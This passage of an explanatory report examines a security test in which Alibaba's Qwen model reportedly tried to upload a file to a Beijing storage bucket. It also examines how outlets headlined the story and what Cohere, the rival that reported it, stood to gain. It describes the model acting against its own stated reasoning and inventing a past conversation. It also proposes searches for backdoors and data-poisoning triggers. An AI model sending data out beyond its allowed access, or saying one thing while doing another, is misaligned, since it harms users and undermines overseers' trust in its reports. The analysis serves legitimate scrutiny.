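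Finding nothing would be harder to interpret, since the model may have made the name up or someone may have deleted the examples. It would still be informative, because the model would have to learn an arbitrary name like "sanmaohe" from somewhere to write it reliably for an attacker. Some hidden behaviour is harder to find by searching. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, on Schneier on Security, quotes researchers who made a dataset of 90 facts that match Hitler's biography. Each is harmless by itself, so a search for suspicious words would not pick them out. Similarly innocent material could teach a model a general tendency to send data out, but it is much harder to see how it could teach a specific bucket name.

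Only Alibaba can carry out this search, and it is also one of the suspects, so a search by an outside auditor with access to the data would be more convincing. The bucket's ownership records would help too. If they showed that no bucket of that name had ever existed, that would nearly rule out an outside collector.

Outsiders can search for triggers without Alibaba's help. They could start with prompts similar to Cohere's, then vary the task, the language, the apparent employer and the kinds of files on the machine. The files should include fake confidential documents, because a backdoor for stealing data might stay inactive when there was nothing to steal. If uploads clearly jumped when one kind of file was present, that would be hard to explain as a training artifact.

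Running the same tests on other companies' models would show how unusual Qwen's behaviour is. If other models sometimes upload test strings to their own makers' clouds, the Beijing address would look like a common side effect of training agents. If only Qwen does it, the cause must be something Alibaba did differently, though that could be as innocent as a carelessly built training environment.

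## How did news outlets frame the story, and how did they treat Cohere as a rival?

News outlets got the main facts of the attempted upload right, but some headlines made it sound more deliberate or more successful than the articles did. Several outlets mentioned that Cohere competes with Alibaba, and Reuters put this in its headline. This rivalry is a good reason to check Cohere's report, though much of the report has held up where outsiders have checked it.

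### How well did the headlines match the articles?

Reuters covered Cohere's announcement on 26 October, and AsiaOne was among the outlets that republished its text. Franzen wrote about it the same day for VentureBeat, a technology site for businesses, and Constantin for The Next Web, another technology site. Cornelißen's report appeared a day later on the German site KIberblick. The table compares their headlines with Cohere's own and shows where the main qualifications appear.

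| Report | Headline wording | What a reader might infer | Blocked connection | Rarity | Training explanation | Cohere's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in AsiaOne | "secretly tried to reach Beijing server" | The model hid what it was doing | Fifth paragraph | Sixth paragraph | Seventh paragraph | Headline and third paragraph |
| Franzen, VentureBeat | "trying to 'phone home' to China" | The model has a channel to its maker | Third paragraph | Further down, and in the link preview | Further down | Fourth paragraph, and again further down |
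| Constantin, The Next Web | "tried to send a file to Beijing in a test" | The model tried to send a file, perhaps a real one | Second paragraph | Subheading | Subheading | Not in the headline, subheading or opening |
| Cornelißen, KIberblick | "Upload-Versuch nach Peking" (attempted upload to Beijing) | The model attempted an upload | First paragraph | Further down | First paragraph | Start of the section on criticism |
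| Cohere's own post | "Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model" | A widely used model has a fault | In the body | In the body | In the body | Promotes its own security practices, as Franzen notes |

The Reuters headline showed that this was a test and that a competitor had reported it, but left out that the behaviour was rare and that the machine had no connection. Constantin's subheading included the rarity and the two explanations Cohere considered, so it was the most useful to people who read no further.

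Many people see a headline only in search results or a social media post, where its wording can differ from that on the page. The Next Web's version for sharing leaves out "in a test". Le Recul's headline on the page describes an attempt during a security test, but its title for browser tabs and search results translates as "Qwen targeted Beijing: is local AI really safe?" VentureBeat instead added a summary to its link preview that includes Cohere's rate and the clean re-run.

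TechCrunch was more sceptical of the alarm and reported that researchers had "quickly dismissed" the espionage threat. But the headline on Сизов's Ukrainian version of its report translates as "Alibaba's AI model Qwen tried to send a file to Beijing from Canada", which could suggest a document crossing a border. According to Cornelißen, The Register reported that the model had invented an earlier conversation in its reasoning text. Reuters didn't include that detail, although it bears directly on the most loaded word in the Reuters headline.

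### Did the model act "secretly"?

Reuters uses the word "secretly" in its headline but nowhere in the article. The closest support is in the second paragraph, where Reuters reports that the model attempted the upload although its reasoning indicated that it would not. A confused model could produce this mismatch between its reasoning text and its commands without hiding anything.

Most readers who see a headline about a model "secretly" trying to reach a server in Beijing will probably think the model wanted to avoid detection. Nobody has shown that it did, and the model wrote its command in plain text where Cohere's logs recorded it. "Secretly" can also mean just that a program contacts a server without telling its user, as plenty of ordinary software does when it checks for updates.

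The words "rival Cohere says" in the Reuters headline attribute the whole headline to Cohere, including its strongest word, "secretly". Cohere didn't use that word in its title or subheading, so it may have come from Reuters rather than from Cohere, which had a commercial reason to use it. Cohere's subheading describes the contradiction and leaves readers to decide what it means, though it obviously encourages them to be suspicious. Reuters could have conveyed the same contradiction by writing that the model had acted against its own stated reasoning.

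### Did it try to "phone home"?

Ordinary software often phones home for routine reasons, such as reporting a crash, because somebody designed it to and its maker runs a server to receive the message. Franzen's headline could therefore lead readers to assume that someone designed the upload and that its destination worked. The article supports neither assumption. Franzen writes that Cohere hasn't established who controlled the storage bucket, which did not exist when VentureBeat checked.

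VentureBeat put the phrase in quotation marks, which headline writers use both to quote someone and to distance themselves from a word. Readers can't tell from the headline which was meant, but it presents calling home as what the model tried to do. Constantin uses a similar expression more carefully, as one of two possibilities, writing in the subheading that Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was a training leftover or "a deliberate way to call home".

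The illustration above Franzen's article, which VentureBeat made with ChatGPT, adds to the impression of a working channel. It shows a laptop hovering over Canada, with a dotted line running to China. The request never reached the internet, because Cohere's test machine had no route to it.

Franzen's text is much more cautious than the headline and picture, and it gives alarmed readers several reasons to calm down. In the first sentence, Franzen predicts that the news will increase scepticism about Chinese models, but adds that it doesn't automatically make all of them less safe than Western ones.

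### How did the Reuters headline spread?

The Peoria, Illinois, radio station 93.3 The Drive posted the Reuters text on its website on 26 October under the headline about the model "secretly" trying to reach Beijing. The Singapore news site AsiaOne used the same headline the next morning and changed little except the spelling.

Because both sites copied the Reuters report word for word, they kept the word "rival", the paragraph about Cohere's business and all the qualifications, any of which a hurried rewrite might have lost. But they also kept Reuters' statement that Alibaba was not immediately available outside regular business hours, which soon went out of date. AsiaOne published it just after ten on a Tuesday morning in both Singapore and Beijing, and readers couldn't tell whether anybody had tried Alibaba again.

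Cohere had released the trace by then, but neither copy mentions it, and there is no sign that Reuters changed its headline. In the trace, the model refers to a conversation that never happened, which gave editors some reason to reconsider the word "secretly", since the model may simply have been confused.

Two days after Cohere's announcement, IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) framed the story more strongly. It kept "secretly", called the test a "Shock Test", and replaced "reach" with "send data". A fixed test string is technically data, but people reading about a Chinese company and a server in Beijing are likely to think of customer records or source code. Reuters had also used "send data" in its opening sentence, then called the contents a "test file" three paragraphs later.

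The IBTimes UK headline casts more doubt on Cohere by replacing Reuters's "rival Cohere says" with "Rival Cohere Claims". IBTimes UK readers got a more frightening account of the event and a stronger hint that it might not be true, but no more help in judging whether it was.

### What did Cohere stand to gain?

Cornelißen describes Cohere's interest most directly, saying that the company sells its own models to governments and so profits when public authorities distrust Chinese open-weight models. Reuters says that Cohere competes with Qwen as a "sovereign AI" provider, but doesn't explain how the report might help Cohere win customers.

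Cohere also has its own open-weight model to promote, Command A+, which it released in May 2026 for developers to download and modify for free. According to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*, the company presented it as a secure alternative at a time when open models were becoming concentrated in China. Nick Frosst, the Cohere co-founder who later warned about Qwen, said that people would own the technology only if companies released it openly. Cohere therefore had a reason to persuade customers that some open-weight models are more trustworthy than others, but no reason to argue against open-weight models in general.

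The October post fits that aim. In its description for search engines, Cohere promises to explain how "untrusted open-weight AI models" can leak data and how a business can protect itself. The post opens by addressing "security chiefs and policymakers" in Ottawa, Washington, London, Berlin and Tokyo, and describes both closed models and self-hosted ones as black boxes. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own premises and hopes to be a supplier they trust, so doubts about both options could bring it business.

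Cohere gains whenever a government worries about depending on a foreign supplier, whether Chinese or American. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models* describes growing interest from potential customers in June 2026, after the US government blocked access to two Anthropic models. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said businesses and governments wanted control over a predictable set of technologies.

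Cohere was moving into cybersecurity at the same time. Deschamps (2026), in *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*, reported on 15 October that Cohere had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE, which builds AI systems to find and fix software flaws. Cohere's press release on the deal also announced a new business, Cohere Cyber, to help companies and governments secure their AI systems. Eleven days after Deschamps's report, Cohere published a warning about a kind of problem these customers might pay it to prevent.

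Cohere also had a commercial interest in Germany. Deschamps lists the German AI company Aleph Alpha among Cohere's recent acquisitions. According to Cornelißen, Aleph Alpha had examined in early October what a model's origin and training mean for companies choosing one.

### Was Cohere asking for restrictions on Chinese models?

Cornelißen writes that Cohere used the same post to call on governments to set requirements for the "Herkunft" of AI models. The German word can mean either where something comes from or how it came about. A rule excluding models from certain countries would hurt Alibaba but not Cohere, whereas both companies would have to comply with a rule that developers document their training data and methods.

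The second kind of rule would be more useful for explaining an event like the attempted upload. If Alibaba had to document Qwen's training environments, an auditor could look there for the bucket's name. A ban based on nationality would keep Qwen out of government offices, but it wouldn't help anyone find a similar fault in a model from another country.

Cohere's leaders differed in tone. In the summary that accompanies Constantin's article, Frosst warns that Qwen models may contact servers in China unprompted. Frosst's portrait appears at the top of the article. At the time, the only unprompted behaviour Cohere had published was one attempted upload by one model, so the warning went well beyond the published evidence. Frosst's use of the plural "models" looks more reasonable now that Vals AI has found three Qwen3.8 models contacting an Alibaba proxy in ordinary runs.

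Ivan Zhang's advice to treat open models like any other program from the internet was less helpful to Cohere commercially, because it also applies to Cohere's Command A+. Zhang said he was not asking for "full regulation." That is consistent with the call in the post, since a government can set conditions for the models it buys without regulating every developer, but it leaves unclear how far Cohere wanted governments to go.

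### Why did the timing matter?

Governments were already restricting Chinese AI when Cohere published its post. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), a notice of 20 October revealed that the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. Agencies could request exceptions, and the order did not apply to national security systems.

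EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) gives the order's original release date as 24 July, nearly three months before the notice. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, described the decision as coming a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model. The announcement did come then, but the department had made the decision in July.

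The order named DeepSeek and its affiliates, not Alibaba. It also covered other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice as quoted by Bot Mutiny. This seems to include a contractor's product built on a downloaded DeepSeek model, even if the product never contacts DeepSeek. Officials applying such a rule would have to decide whether a Chinese model is safe when run on their own machines, and Cohere's post attacks the belief that it is.

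Cohere could hardly have planned the discovery around these events. The run took place on 23 October, after both the AISLE deal and the DeepSeek order had become public. But Cohere could choose when to publish, and it did so only three days after the run. Another week or two would have given it time to run the same tests on other models, including its own, and to release the trace with the post instead of after critics asked for it. There is no evidence that it hurried because of the DeepSeek order, and it might also have wanted to warn customers quickly if it believed they were at risk.

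### How much should Cohere's interest count?

Franzen reports that developers on X considered Cohere "clearly conflicted", and himself notes its "commercial stake in the findings". Both descriptions are fair, but a competitor also has the expertise and motivation to look for problems that a model's maker might prefer not to publicise. Knowing that Cohere is a rival gives readers a reason to be careful, but doesn't help them decide which of its claims to doubt.

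Some of its claims require little trust, since outsiders can repeat the prefilling tests. The trace is harder to verify because it records a single rare event, but outsiders could partly check it by feeding it to the model and calculating how likely the model was to write each token. If someone at Cohere had made up the trace, it would probably contain many words that Qwen would almost never choose. A few very unlikely steps would be normal for a behaviour this rare, but dozens would suggest a forgery.

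This check would not catch someone who had secretly supplied the start of the upload command and let the model write the rest. Nobody has produced evidence that Cohere did this, and Cohere says the original attempt was unprompted. Cohere risked embarrassment by releasing the trace if its account was wrong, and one sceptic who read the trace became more convinced that Qwen invents suspicious addresses.

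Outsiders have to take Cohere's word for the rate, the correct answer on the re-run and the sandbox blocking the upload, but all three make the incident look less serious. A company inventing figures to damage a competitor would be unlikely to choose a rate below one in 100,000, or to volunteer that the model did the task properly the next time. Cohere also suggested that the behavior could be an innocent leftover from training, and Reuters reports that its examples included "unscrubbed data" from the environments where Alibaba trained the model.

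Cohere's commercial interest is more likely to have influenced what it chose to test, publish and emphasise. Suppose Cohere tested five models, including its own, and each issued one strange command in 100,000 calls. It would have a commercial reason to publish a post about one of the other four. Every fact in the post could be true, and readers would still wrongly conclude that the competitor's model was unusual. The missing comparison with other models is therefore a bigger weakness than any suspicion that Cohere made something up.

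Cohere's references to a "diagnostic file" and attempts to get credentials deserve similar caution. Readers can accept what Cohere recorded and still reject its description of the events.

Cohere's critics and supporters may have interests too. Zenity, which found invented Alibaba addresses in a smaller Qwen model, sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if companies worry about them. Vals AI's records are more useful for checking Cohere's story because they come from evaluations Vals AI had run for other purposes.
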